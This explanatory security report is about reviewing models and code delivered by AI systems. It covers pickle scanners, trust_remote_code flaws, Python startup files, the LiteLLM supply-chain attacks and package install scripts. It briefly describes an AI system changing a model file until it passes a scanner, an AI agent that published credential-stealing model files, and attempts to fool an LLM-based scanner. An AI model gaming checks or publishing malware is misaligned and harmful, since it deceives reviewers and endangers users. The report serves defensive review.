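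### What practitioners thought the settings did

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Nine of those 53 gave cybersecurity as their main field.

The participants saw short programs that loaded a shared model and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10. They also gave reasons for any discomfort.

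| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Four of the eight people who still worried with safe mode on were cybersecurity specialists, so 40 of the 44 participants from other fields did not raise code execution as a concern.

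Some of this confidence is reasonable, because safe mode does block the simplest attacks. The figures for the unprotected settings are more worrying, because participants were more comfortable with PyTorch's even though both let a file run any code. The names may explain part of the difference, since "safe_mode=False" contains a warning and "weights_only=False" does not. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and direct contact, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. Tests on participants' paired answers suggest the rise in comfort was not due to chance.

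### Where the model's code comes from

Anyone who loads a model from a weights-only format still has to trust the code that defines the model. If an AI system delivers that code as a Python file alongside the weights, importing the file can run anything in it, even if the weights format is safe.

Hugging Face's Transformers library can import a model's code automatically. For a type of model it already supports, the library reads the settings file and uses its own built-in code. For other types, the model's repository may include Python files, which the library can download and run with the user's permissions if the option trust_remote_code is enabled. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository contained a Python file that defined the model's configuration.

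PyTorch Hub loads models from GitHub by downloading a repository and running its hubconf.py file to build the model. Its trust_repo option, which is similar to trust_remote_code, determines whether PyTorch asks the user to confirm first. Neither option checks the code or limits what it can do, so a user who turns one on is accepting the risk of running that code.

Developers often misunderstand trust_remote_code. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 developer discussions about the two options, most of them on GitHub. Some developers thought trust_remote_code only gave permission to load a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which means requesting one exact version of a repository. Pinning is a useful precaution because it prevents the owner from swapping in different code after a review, but it doesn't protect against code that was harmful from the start.

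### How much code comes with models

To find out how common such code is, Siddiq and colleagues collected information on all the repositories they could list on five model-sharing sites. They counted a repository as having custom code if it had a "custom_code" tag or contained Python files with names that the loading libraries look for. They counted every repository on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

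| Site | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The total is about 46,000 repositories. Some models may appear twice, because OpenCSG added a feature in 2024 for copying repositories from other sites. For PyTorch Hub, the total includes only the 26 listed entries, although users can load a model from any public GitHub repository.

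The low share on Hugging Face is also a poor guide to how often a reviewer of AI-built models will see custom code. People add custom code when a model has a new architecture, and most existing repositories reuse an old one. The number of new repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba released new model families.

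The researchers then looked for security problems in the code. The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, but many were extra scripts that would never run when a model was loaded. The researchers narrowed the set to 67,009 by tracing function calls from the files that the libraries open first. This method may have missed some files because Python programs can choose what code to run while they are running.

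Bandit, a tool that checks Python code for risky patterns, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Over three quarters of its findings were uses of "assert", a common way to check assumptions that is rarely dangerous. Semgrep, a second tool, flagged 4.6%, and its most common finding was code that loaded data in unsafe ways, often with pickle. Code shipped with a Safetensors file can therefore load a separate pickle file.

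YARA, which searches files for known signs of malware, matched 7% of the repositories. But 83% of the matches were for a signature of a 3D graphics file format, and most of the rest were for text associated with virtual machines. Siddiq and colleagues do not treat these as clear evidence of malware. The study shows that a lot of unreviewed code runs when people load models, but does not reliably estimate how much of it is malicious.

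None of the five sites had a sandbox for custom code that runs during loading. OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions before accepting them, but a review process that is practical for 16 repositories is hardly practical for two million.

### When the loader ignores a refusal

Reviewers should leave trust_remote_code off by default. But in 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in two popular tools that could let a repository's code run even with the setting off.

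vLLM runs large language models for many users at once. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, published in March, its code for two kinds of model always turned trust_remote_code on for some components, even if the user had explicitly turned it off. Version 0.18.0 fixed this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes the same mistake, names the models as NemotronVL and KimiK25, and calls the mistake an incomplete fix for two earlier flaws.

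The other was Transformers itself. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the code for loading LightGlue models at one step took the value of trust_remote_code from the model's own settings file, so an attacker who wrote that file could override the user's setting. GitLab lists every version before 5.5.0 as vulnerable.

Both tools correctly checked the user's setting in their main loading code, but a component for a particular kind of model did not pass that setting along. Reviewers should therefore look for Python files in a delivery before loading it and read any they find, even if they plan to leave the setting off.

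## Scanning model files without loading them

Reviewers can read every Python file in a delivery if there are only a few, but model files are harder to read. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded the steps that rebuild pickle-based models, and the average record had 2,995 entries. Few people will check a list that long, so reviewers use scanners, which are programs that examine a file for signs of malicious content, usually without loading it.

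### Lists of names

A static scanner examines a file without running it. For a pickle file, it first finds the instructions, which may be inside an archive, and lists them much as Python's disassembler does. It then compares the names of the functions and classes in those instructions with a list. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes such a scanner, which checks every pickle file uploaded to the site. The site shows the names next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

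Three common open-source scanners use different kinds of list. ModelScan mainly flags files that use any name on a list of dangerous ones. Fickling flags files that use any name missing from a list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches. A list of dangerous names misses those its maintainers don't know about, while a list of safe names also flags harmless models that use unlisted names.

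A function's name reveals little about why a file uses it. Python's getattr function, for example, fetches a named part of an object. An attacker could use it, but YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model, also uses it to find the method that runs one of its own components. All three scanners flagged that model when Qin and colleagues tested them.

### Loading the file and watching

A dynamic scanner loads the file and records what it does, rather than inferring its behavior from names. But loading the file is the risk the reviewer wanted to avoid, so the scanner needs its own sandbox. Qin and colleagues left one such tool, ModelTracer, out of their comparison because it is unsafe to run locally. A dynamic scan also covers only what the file does during that run.

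Static scanners are safer than loading the file, but they still parse it, so cautious reviewers run them in a sandbox, just as they would the GNU Binutils tools.

### How the scanners performed

*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study from the cybersecurity college SANS, examined whether static analysis could screen models from public sites before they enter an organisation's store of trusted models. Nice collected clean model files of three kinds, made poisoned versions with several types of high-risk instruction, and tested four tools on them: Python's disassembler, Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan. Static analysis could detect the added instructions, but some tools flagged too many clean models and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concluded that using a single tool to pass or fail files is "brittle".

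Three other studies from 2026 show how large these differences can be. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) tested scanners on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. Qin and colleagues used 1,051 files, 92 of them malicious. In *Beyond F1*, a study from eBay, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) made their own test files and sorted them into 145 groups: 70 malicious, 65 harmless and 10 deliberately malformed.

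| Scanner | Test | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Ohayon and colleagues | 0% | 100% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Ohayon and colleagues | 2.5% | 100% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Ohayon and colleagues | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% |
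| Fickling | Lan and colleagues | 0% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 0% | 92.3% |

ModelScan flagged every harmless file in one test and none in another. Trail of Bits, which makes Fickling, reports in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that the tool caught every malicious file in the company's own test set and passed 99% of the safe ones. The studies used different files and tool versions, and they did not all count the same output as an alarm. The labels on test files can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues dropped one model from the PickleBall study's malicious collection after they inspected it, ran it in a sandbox and found it harmless.

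Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a false alarm. The harmless files that Fickling and ModelAudit flagged in the eBay test used pickle features that can run code. Lan and colleagues count these warnings as errors but accept that they may be useful. A reviewer deciding whether to load a file from an untrusted author would probably want them.

The rates from Qin's and Lan's tests also exclude files for which a scanner gave no result. ModelScan's perfect score in the eBay test covers only 67 of the 135 groups with a known answer, and it failed to finish scanning 48 of the 70 malicious groups. In Qin's test, it marked 7 malicious files as safe, and the published rates imply that it gave no result for another 9. A review script that accepts any file that doesn't trigger an alarm would accept all 16.

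A second scanner can help, since ModelAudit and Fickling each caught all 48 malicious groups that ModelScan did not finish scanning. But combining scanners can't reduce false alarms if any one of them can reject a file. ModelAudit alone flagged 60 of the 65 harmless groups, and adding ModelScan and Fickling left that number unchanged.

### Scanners that do more than compare names

SafePickle replaces the list of names with a trained classifier. It calculates the proportion of a file's pickle instructions that belong to each type, without recording which functions the file refers to. Ohayon and colleagues labelled their 727 files by converting the pickle instructions into equivalent Python code and inspecting the result, then trained several classifiers on the proportions.

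The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It caught 87.5% of the malicious test files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. These rates match 14 out of 16 malicious files and 126 out of 130 harmless ones, so missing one more malicious file would have lowered the detection rate by about six percentage points.

The researchers report an F1 score of 90.01% for the random forest and 62.75% for the best existing scanner. F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are real. The two scores do not seem comparable, because the first matches an average over malicious and harmless files, while the second is for malicious files alone. On malicious files alone, the random forest scores about 82%, still well ahead of the scanner.

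The random forest trained on the researchers' own files did less well on files from elsewhere. On the PickleBall study's collection, it caught 93% of the malicious files but also flagged about 39% of the harmless ones. PickleScan caught 97% of the malicious files and flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. A reviewer whose files differ from the random forest's training data can therefore expect more false alarms than the main result suggests.

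DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, considers both the names of the functions a file calls and the context in which it uses them. It simulates the loading process without carrying out the dangerous steps, then gives the relevant parts of the simulation record to a language model, which judges whether the file is using its functions for an ordinary purpose. On the researchers' own benchmark, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. It took about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the list-based scanners.

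That result depended on DITTO's language model, which is normally a DeepSeek model. DITTO missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano and made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. A file's author might also try to mislead the language model. The researchers tried this and failed, but they do not rule out that a more sophisticated attempt would work.

### What a "safe" label on Hugging Face means

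Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file whenever someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, added detection of risky pickle files in August 2025, but the version that Ohayon and colleagues tested caught only 3.8% of their malicious files. Hugging Face also shows results from PickleScan and from scanners by the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), which collects results from many antivirus programs, announced in October 2025 that its findings would appear there too.

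Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 1, 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Some of these models may be harmless, because Protect AI flags any code execution, whatever its purpose. It does this because attackers can make harmful code look innocent.

Qin and colleagues later studied a smaller set of files, from repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files in these repositories and labeled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers treated all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless in their tests. About 9.3% of the repositories contained pickle-based models. Kellas and colleagues found 44.9% in March 2025, but their survey included older repositories.

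Malicious models seem to be very rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. People had downloaded these five 2,428 times. The true number of malicious repositories may be higher, since a scan can miss malicious files and Hugging Face had removed other malicious repositories two days earlier.

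False alarms are much more common. In a forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owners of a model that rates the severity of software flaws dispute an "unsafe" warning on their repository. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code inside model weights is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner checks whether the code could do harm. JFrog claims that this eliminates 96% of the false alarms raised by other scanners on Hugging Face.

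A "safe" label means that the scanners found none of the signs they look for. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user. Digregorio and colleagues found a "Safe" label on a file in a format that none of the site's scanners supported. A missing label may mean that the file has not been scanned yet or that the scan failed. Scans of this kind also cannot show how a model will behave in use.

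The danger may also lie in files that the label doesn't cover. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that JFrog discovered on November 24, 2026. An AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had published a supposed language model whose files stole credentials, and had leaked its own keys by testing the model. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, which drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

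### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 files, 100 of them malicious, a scanner that catches 95% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce 95 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
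| Passed | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are real. Someone who has investigated twenty alarms and found only one that was real may not look closely at the next twenty.

A better scanner helps less than its test results suggest. With DITTO's rates, the same 100,000 files would produce 100 real alarms and about 699 false ones, so 12.5% of the alarms would be real. In DITTO's own benchmark, about 93% were real, because almost 9% of the files were malicious. Lan and colleagues likewise warn that the share of alarms that are real in their test does not predict the share in ordinary use.

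Nobody knows what share of the files an AI system delivers is malicious, and it may differ greatly from the share on a public site. If it were one in ten, 84% of the alarms from the scanner in the illustration would be correct. But 500 of the 88,700 files it passed would be malicious, so a "safe" result would be much less reliable.

### Authors who can test against the scanner

Researchers have repeatedly made malicious files that evade scanners. A scanner's detection rate describes its results on a particular set of files, and most of the people who made those files had not prepared for that scanner. An attacker with a copy of the scanner can test each file and deliver only those it doesn't flag. The scanner will then catch none of the files this attacker delivers, even if it caught 95% of last year's samples.

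The list-based scanners are free to download and usually take seconds or less, so an AI system that can run commands could use them as it works. A system told to deliver a model that passes the scan may keep changing the file until it passes, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone. Reviewers can make this harder by using a scanner that the system cannot run and by not sending it the detailed results.

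SafePickle caught all nine files that Ohayon and colleagues recreated from an earlier study of evasion, but those files were designed to defeat other scanners. The team leaves for future work tests against attackers who deliberately alter the mix of instructions in their files.

Scanning is still worth the few seconds it takes, because many attackers, including most of those in the PickleBall study, don't try to hide. In Qin's test, PickleScan flagged every malicious file it could read. A scan can also catch a tampered file that an AI system downloaded and unknowingly passed on, since the attacker may not have prepared for the reviewer's scanner.

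False alarms are also less of a problem for a reviewer of AI work than for a public site. The reviewer can send back any file that a scanner flags or fails to read and ask for the weights in Safetensors instead, while Hugging Face can't easily ask thousands of strangers to save their models again. If a pickle file passes the scan, the reviewer should still open it with the restricted loader, inside a sandbox.

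## Code that runs when Python imports or starts

Many AI deliveries consist of Python code, and even a safe weights file usually comes with some. Tools that help a reviewer understand or test this code often import it first, which runs part of it.

### What an import runs

A Python module is normally a text file of Python statements. Suppose a file called greeting.py contains this:

```python
print("Loading the greeting module")

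def greet(name):
    print("Hello, " + name)
```

A reviewer who wants to try the greet function might start Python and type `import greeting`. Python prints "Loading the greeting module" before the reviewer has called anything. It doesn't print "Hello", because defining a function only stores its body for later. The Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15* lists the steps of an import: Python finds the file, reads it, compiles it and executes all its top-level code. If the first line deleted a folder instead of printing a message, the folder would be gone before the reviewer could use the function.

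Top-level code covers more of a module than people may expect.

| Part of a module | Does it run on import? |
|---|---|
| Statements outside any function or class | Yes |
| The body of a top-level class | Yes |
| Default values for a top-level function's arguments | Yes |
| The body of a function | Only if something calls it |
| Code under the usual `if __name__ == "__main__":` test | No, only when someone runs the file directly |
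| Other modules that the top-level code imports | Yes, along with any that those modules import |

Importing one module from a package also runs the package's initialization file, `__init__.py`. A reviewer who reads a short module and then imports it may therefore run a lot of code they haven't read.

Python 3.15, released on October 9, 2026, lets programmers write `lazy import`, which makes large programs start faster by delaying loading a module until the program first uses it. This only changes when the module's code runs, so an import that seems to do nothing when a reviewer tries it may run the module's code halfway through a later test.

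Python can parse source code without running it. Its ast module turns the source text into a syntax tree, a structured description of the statements in a file. The tree for greeting.py has two main branches, one for the call to print, with its text, and one for the definition of a function called greet, with one argument. Python prints nothing while it builds this tree. A reviewer's script can then use the tree to list every function, import and docstring (the description at the top of a function or module).

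The ast module's manual warns that a large or complex enough input can crash Python, so even ast should be used in a sandbox. It also works only on source code, and some Python modules are compiled machine code that runs on import. A reviewer who receives one should ask for the source.

### Review tools that import what they examine

Several common tools import a module, which runs its code, to describe it or find its tests. Their manuals mention this, but someone going by the tools' names might expect them only to read the file.

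| Tool | What the reviewer wants | What the tool imports |
|---|---|---|
| unittest's test discovery | To find the tests in a folder and run them | Every file whose name fits the test pattern |
| pytest with `--collect-only` | A list of the tests, without running them | The test files, and setup files called conftest.py |
| Sphinx's autodoc extension | Web pages made from a project's docstrings | Every module it documents |
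| pydoc | A module's documentation as text | The module |
| Python's `help("greeting")` | The same, during an interactive session | The module |

Pytest's `--collect-only` option doesn't run the test functions, but pytest still imports the test files to find them. Test files nearly always import the code they test, so finding the tests usually runs the top-level code in much of the project.

Documentation tools import modules because a live function has its docstring attached, including any docstring the program assembled while loading. The manuals for both autodoc and pydoc warn that importing a module runs its top-level code. They suggest that authors put code under the `__name__` test if it should run only when the file is started as a program. This advice helps careful authors avoid accidents, but it doesn't protect a reviewer, because the file's author decides whether to follow it.

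Other tools do similar jobs by reading the source code without running it. Pyflakes and Ruff look for likely mistakes, Black reformats code, and Bandit, which Siddiq and colleagues used on model repositories, looks for risky patterns. Sphinx AutoAPI builds documentation pages by parsing a project instead of importing it.

A reviewer can still undo this protection by using the project's own settings. Sphinx runs its configuration file, conf.py, as Python code at the start of every build, whichever extension reads the docstrings. Some code checkers can also load plugins listed in a settings file in the project folder. Reviewers should therefore supply their own configuration when they run these tools on an untrusted project.

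### Files that Python reads as it starts

Some code runs without anyone importing the package that contains it. When Python starts, it normally loads the site module, which sets where Python looks for installed packages. According to the Python documentation's *site* page, this module also looks in the package folders for files ending in .pth. Most lines in a .pth file name another folder to search for modules. But Python executes a line as code if it begins with "import" followed by a space or tab.

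This happens every time Python starts, whether or not the program uses the package. One import line can also hold several statements. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) calls the execution of code "a side effect of the implementation", although some developers now depend on it. In a forum discussion of *PEP 829*, the maintainer of coverage.py, which measures how much of a program its tests run, explained that a .pth file lets the tool start measuring before the tested code runs. The tool needs this when a test launches other Python programs that it doesn't control.

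A .pth file does nothing in an ordinary download folder. It becomes active when an installer puts it in a package folder, or when a reviewer uses a delivered virtual environment (a self-contained set of Python packages with its own package folder). It then affects every Python tool that uses that environment. Bandit reads the source it checks without running it, but Bandit is a Python program, so starting it in an affected environment would run the .pth file's code before the check began.

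Reviewers can avoid this by keeping review tools in their own environment, separate from anything the AI system delivered, or by starting Python with the -S option, which skips the site module. With -S, Python can't find most installed packages, but a script that uses only the standard ast module will still work.

The site module also tries to import modules named sitecustomize and usercustomize. Administrators use sitecustomize to set up Python for everyone on a machine. A reviewer checking a package for startup code should look for modules with these names as well as .pth files.

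### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that gives programs one interface to models from many AI companies. It often holds the access keys for all of them. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious LiteLLM releases on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to the compromised Trivy scanner, which the developers used in their automated checks.

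Both releases contained code to steal credentials, but different actions triggered it. In version 1.82.7, the code was in proxy_server.py and ran when a program imported that module, according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a file called litellm_init.pth, which also ran the credential-stealing code whenever Python started. Trend Micro gives the upload times as 10:39 and 10:52 UTC.

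PyPI's *Incident Report* says that the malware "ran on install", while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) says that it ran when any module from the package was imported. Neither official summary is accurate for both releases. Installing 1.82.7 did not run the code, and importing other parts of LiteLLM without loading the proxy module would not have run it either. Installing 1.82.8 put the .pth file in place, and the code ran the next time Python started. On an automated test server, that may happen within seconds, so "on install" is close enough for someone deciding whether to replace their passwords, but it is misleading for a reviewer who thinks that installing a package without importing it is a safe way to inspect it.

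The difference also affects how people check for the malware. LiteLLM's notice suggests running `pip show litellm` to see which version is installed. But pip, Python's standard package installer, is a Python program, so running it from the affected environment would run the malicious code again. The notice also recommends using the `find` command to search the package folder for `litellm_init.pth`, which is the better first step because `find` doesn't start Python.

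PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious releases. It received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM said in its notice that the releases were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and gives a timeline, and because LiteLLM also warned in the notice that anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected.

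PyPI used the download count to estimate what share of installations fetch whatever version is newest. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or about 258,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of that, and PyPI gives a range of 40% to 50%. The number of machines that ran the code is unknown, since one machine can download a package many times and some that received 1.82.7 never imported the proxy module.

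Many of these people may not have chosen LiteLLM. The notice lists AI agent frameworks among the packages that could have pulled it in as a dependency. An AI-built project could have passed it on to a reviewer this way, as with the altered Cline release in February.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on October 21, 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to push and approve the malicious release.

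LiteLLM version 1.107.0 contained both a .pth file and a sitecustomize module, so its code ran every time Python started, even if nothing imported LiteLLM (OSV, *MAL-2026-2144*, 2026). That version was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, according to the times in Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). The official container images had escaped the March attack because they used fixed versions of their dependencies, but this time the attackers' release reached them too.

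Reading LiteLLM's source code on GitHub would not have revealed either attack. FutureSearch (2026), which discovered the March attack, found no GitHub release that matched 1.82.8. The GitHub source for 1.107.0 existed but lacked the malicious files, which the attackers added when the package was built or uploaded. LiteLLM's official pipeline signed the resulting package, according to Cornelißen. To know what a dependency will do, a reviewer has to examine the package file that the installer downloads.

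A scan may not establish whether a package is safe. OSV's entry for the October attack lists the startup files by name, but it also reproduces an assessment in which Amazon Inspector, an automated scanning service, found no harmful code in version 1.107.0 and nothing unusual in its .pth files. The entry does not explain the contradiction.

### PEP 829 and the new startup files

Python's developers had for years discussed removing code execution from .pth files. On March 31, 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, Barry Warsaw submitted PEP 829, a formal proposal to change how packages run code at startup. Python's Steering Council, the elected group that decides on such proposals, accepted it on April 24, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 829?*, and the change shipped in Python 3.15.

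The proposal separates the two jobs of a .pth file. These files will still add folders to Python's search path, while new files ending in .start will list code to run. Each line of a .start file names a module and a function inside it. At startup, Python imports the module and calls the function with no arguments.

Packages have three years to move their code. The released documentation sets out the following timetable.

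| Python version | Import lines in .pth files | .start files |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 and earlier | Run | Have no effect |
| 3.15 to 3.17 | Run, unless the package folder has a .start file with the same name | Run |
| 3.18 and 3.19 | Python ignores them silently | Run |
| 3.20 | Python ignores them and prints a warning | Run |

Python 3.15 therefore does not protect against a .pth file like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8. It reports the old import lines only in verbose mode. If Python keeps its yearly release schedule, the first version to ignore these lines will be released in 2029, and many machines will still have older versions.

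During the changeover, one package can also run different startup code on different machines. The documentation advises package authors who support both old and new Python versions to include both a .pth file and a .start file. Python 3.14 runs the import line in the .pth file, while Python 3.15 ignores that line and follows the .start file. The two files should do the same thing, but nothing enforces this. A reviewer needs to read both, because a test on 3.15 won't show what runs on 3.14.

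Warsaw acknowledged in his draft that "a malicious package can still cause arbitrary code execution via entry points", meaning the functions named in .start files. He argued that a named function in a module is easier for people and scanners to examine than a line of code in a configuration file. He also hoped that a later version of Python would let administrators decide which packages may run code at startup, but left the design of that policy to a future proposal.

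In the discussion of *PEP 829*, some Python developers objected to calling the change a security improvement. One argued that the text should mention security only to state that the change is "not in any way a security feature". Another pointed out that a malicious package can run its code in other ways, so lacking a .start file doesn't make it safer to install. Critics also worried that the change would break legitimate packages for little benefit, and one posted a mock proposal to leave .pth files alone.

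A supporter replied that the separation would make some problems easier to manage. Once Python stops running import lines, a scanner will be able to tell from a package's list of files whether it uses a .start file to run code, without interpreting the contents of .pth files. The critics agreed that this makes packages easier to audit, but said the real security boundary is still the decision to install a package.

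The Steering Council approved the change but largely accepted the critics' description of it. In its decision, posted in the *PEP 829* forum thread, the Council asked Warsaw to acknowledge that the threat of an installed package running malicious code at startup is unchanged. The benefit, it said, is that reviewers can inspect a named function more easily than an opaque string of code.

Only reviewers who examine a package before installing it get that benefit. They also need to read more than the named function, because Python first imports the function's module, which runs the module's top-level code and the package's `__init__.py`. The sitecustomize module, which the October attackers also used, still runs in Python 3.15 without appearing in any .start file.

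## Build and install scripts

To examine a package before installing it, a reviewer has to download it, and some standard download tools run code from the package.

Installing a package often involves more than copying files. Some packages contain C code that the installer must compile for the user's machine. Others fetch extra components, such as the web browser that the automation tool Puppeteer downloads. Package formats therefore let authors include commands for these jobs, and these commands can do anything the user's account allows.

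### From source distribution to wheel

Python packages come as wheels or source distributions. A wheel is ready to install. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* describes wheels as renamed ZIP files, which pip unpacks onto the disk without running any of their code. Before pip can install a source distribution, a build program has to turn it into a wheel. The package's author names the build program in pyproject.toml.

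pip's *Build System Interface* lists the main stages of a build. The table divides them into smaller steps and marks where the package's code can run.

| What pip does | Can the package's code run? |
|---|---|
| Downloads the archive and unpacks it | No |
| Creates a separate environment for the build | No |
| Installs the build program and any other packages the build needs | Not yet, but if one of those is a source distribution, pip has to build it too |
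| Calls the build program to find out whether it needs anything else | Yes |
| Calls it for the package's name, version and dependencies | Yes |
| Calls it to produce the wheel | Yes |
| Unpacks the wheel into the package folder | No |

A package's author can choose any build program, including one inside the package. Most authors choose a well-known one, but that doesn't make the build safe. Setuptools, for example, runs setup.py, which can contain any Python code.

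pip's documentation calls the build environment "isolated", but this only means that the build has its own set of Python packages. The environment is not a sandbox, and code that runs in it can read the user's files and use the network.

A package's code can run before pip starts building the wheel, because pip first needs a list of the package's dependencies, and the build program may have to generate it. A tool that only lists dependencies can therefore run the package's code. `pip download` can also run it, although it installs nothing. In a forum thread, *Pip download*, a pip developer explained that pip used the build to check the package's name and version, because no standard guaranteed that the filename gave them correctly. The blog post *Python packaging* advises never using pip to download or test an untrusted source distribution, and fetching the archive directly from PyPI instead.

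Wheels avoid this problem because they include a metadata file that lists their dependencies, as piwheels' *Archive* (2026) explains. Package registries can also publish that file separately. Since pip 25.3, `pip install --dry-run` and `pip lock`, which only work out what to install, have used the separate file where it exists instead of downloading the whole package, according to the PyPA, which maintains pip. This doesn't help with a package that exists only as a source distribution.

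Unpacking a wheel is much safer than building one, but its safety still depends on the unpacking code. In February 2026, Debian packaged pip 26.0, which fixed a path traversal flaw (CVE-2026-1703). In a path traversal attack, an archive contains filenames that point outside the destination folder, so unpacking it can put files elsewhere on the disk.

### npm install scripts

A JavaScript package can list commands in its package.json file under the names preinstall, install and postinstall. For most of npm's history, `npm install` ran these commands automatically for every package it installed, including dependencies of dependencies. If a package contained a binding.gyp file, which describes code to compile, npm started a build even if the package listed no install script.

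Attackers used this feature on a large scale in November 2025. *How We're Protecting Our Newsroom from npm Supply Chain Attacks* (Sobol, 2025) describes Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that compromised 796 npm packages with a combined 132 million downloads a month. Its preinstall scripts stole credentials, installed backdoors and in some cases wiped developers' working environments. These figures come from Sobol, an engineer at the Seattle Times, not from the npm registry, and the download count does not show how many machines ran the worm. The Seattle Times escaped only because nobody there ran `npm install` or `npm update` during the attack.

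GitHub, which owns npm, changed the default eight months later. npm 12, released in July 2026, no longer runs install scripts from dependencies unless the project allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The block also covers automatic builds for packages with a binding.gyp file. According to npm's manual, the installer skips the scripts and lists the affected packages at the end so the user can review them.

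Version 12 also refuses dependencies that come from a Git repository or an arbitrary web address, unless the user allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that, in earlier versions, the settings file in a Git dependency could replace the Git program with another one. The replacement could run code even when the user had installed with `--ignore-scripts`, npm's option for disabling scripts.

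GitHub is also restricting the access tokens that let automated systems publish packages without a second login step. From about January 2027, a person will have to approve each release that one of these tokens submits. This should slow worms that spread with stolen tokens, but it doesn't affect what a package can do once someone installs it.

### Defaults at the end of 2026

npm was the last of the three main JavaScript package managers to block these scripts. pnpm did so in January 2025, according to *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code*, and Yarn (2026) announced the same change in April 2026. pip still builds source distributions by default. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 mentions no change to this among the main new features.

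| Tool | Does a dependency's code run during installation? | Delay before accepting new releases |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | No. npm skips the scripts and lists them | Available, but off |
| pnpm 11 and 12 | No. The installation fails if a dependency has a build script that the project has not allowed | One day, with exceptions |
| Yarn 4.15 | No | One day for new projects |
| pip 26.2 | Yes, if pip has to build a source distribution | Available, but off |

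None of these defaults applies to older versions, so a reviewer should check which version is installed. For example, npm 11.16 and later npm 11 releases only warn about scripts that npm 12 would block.

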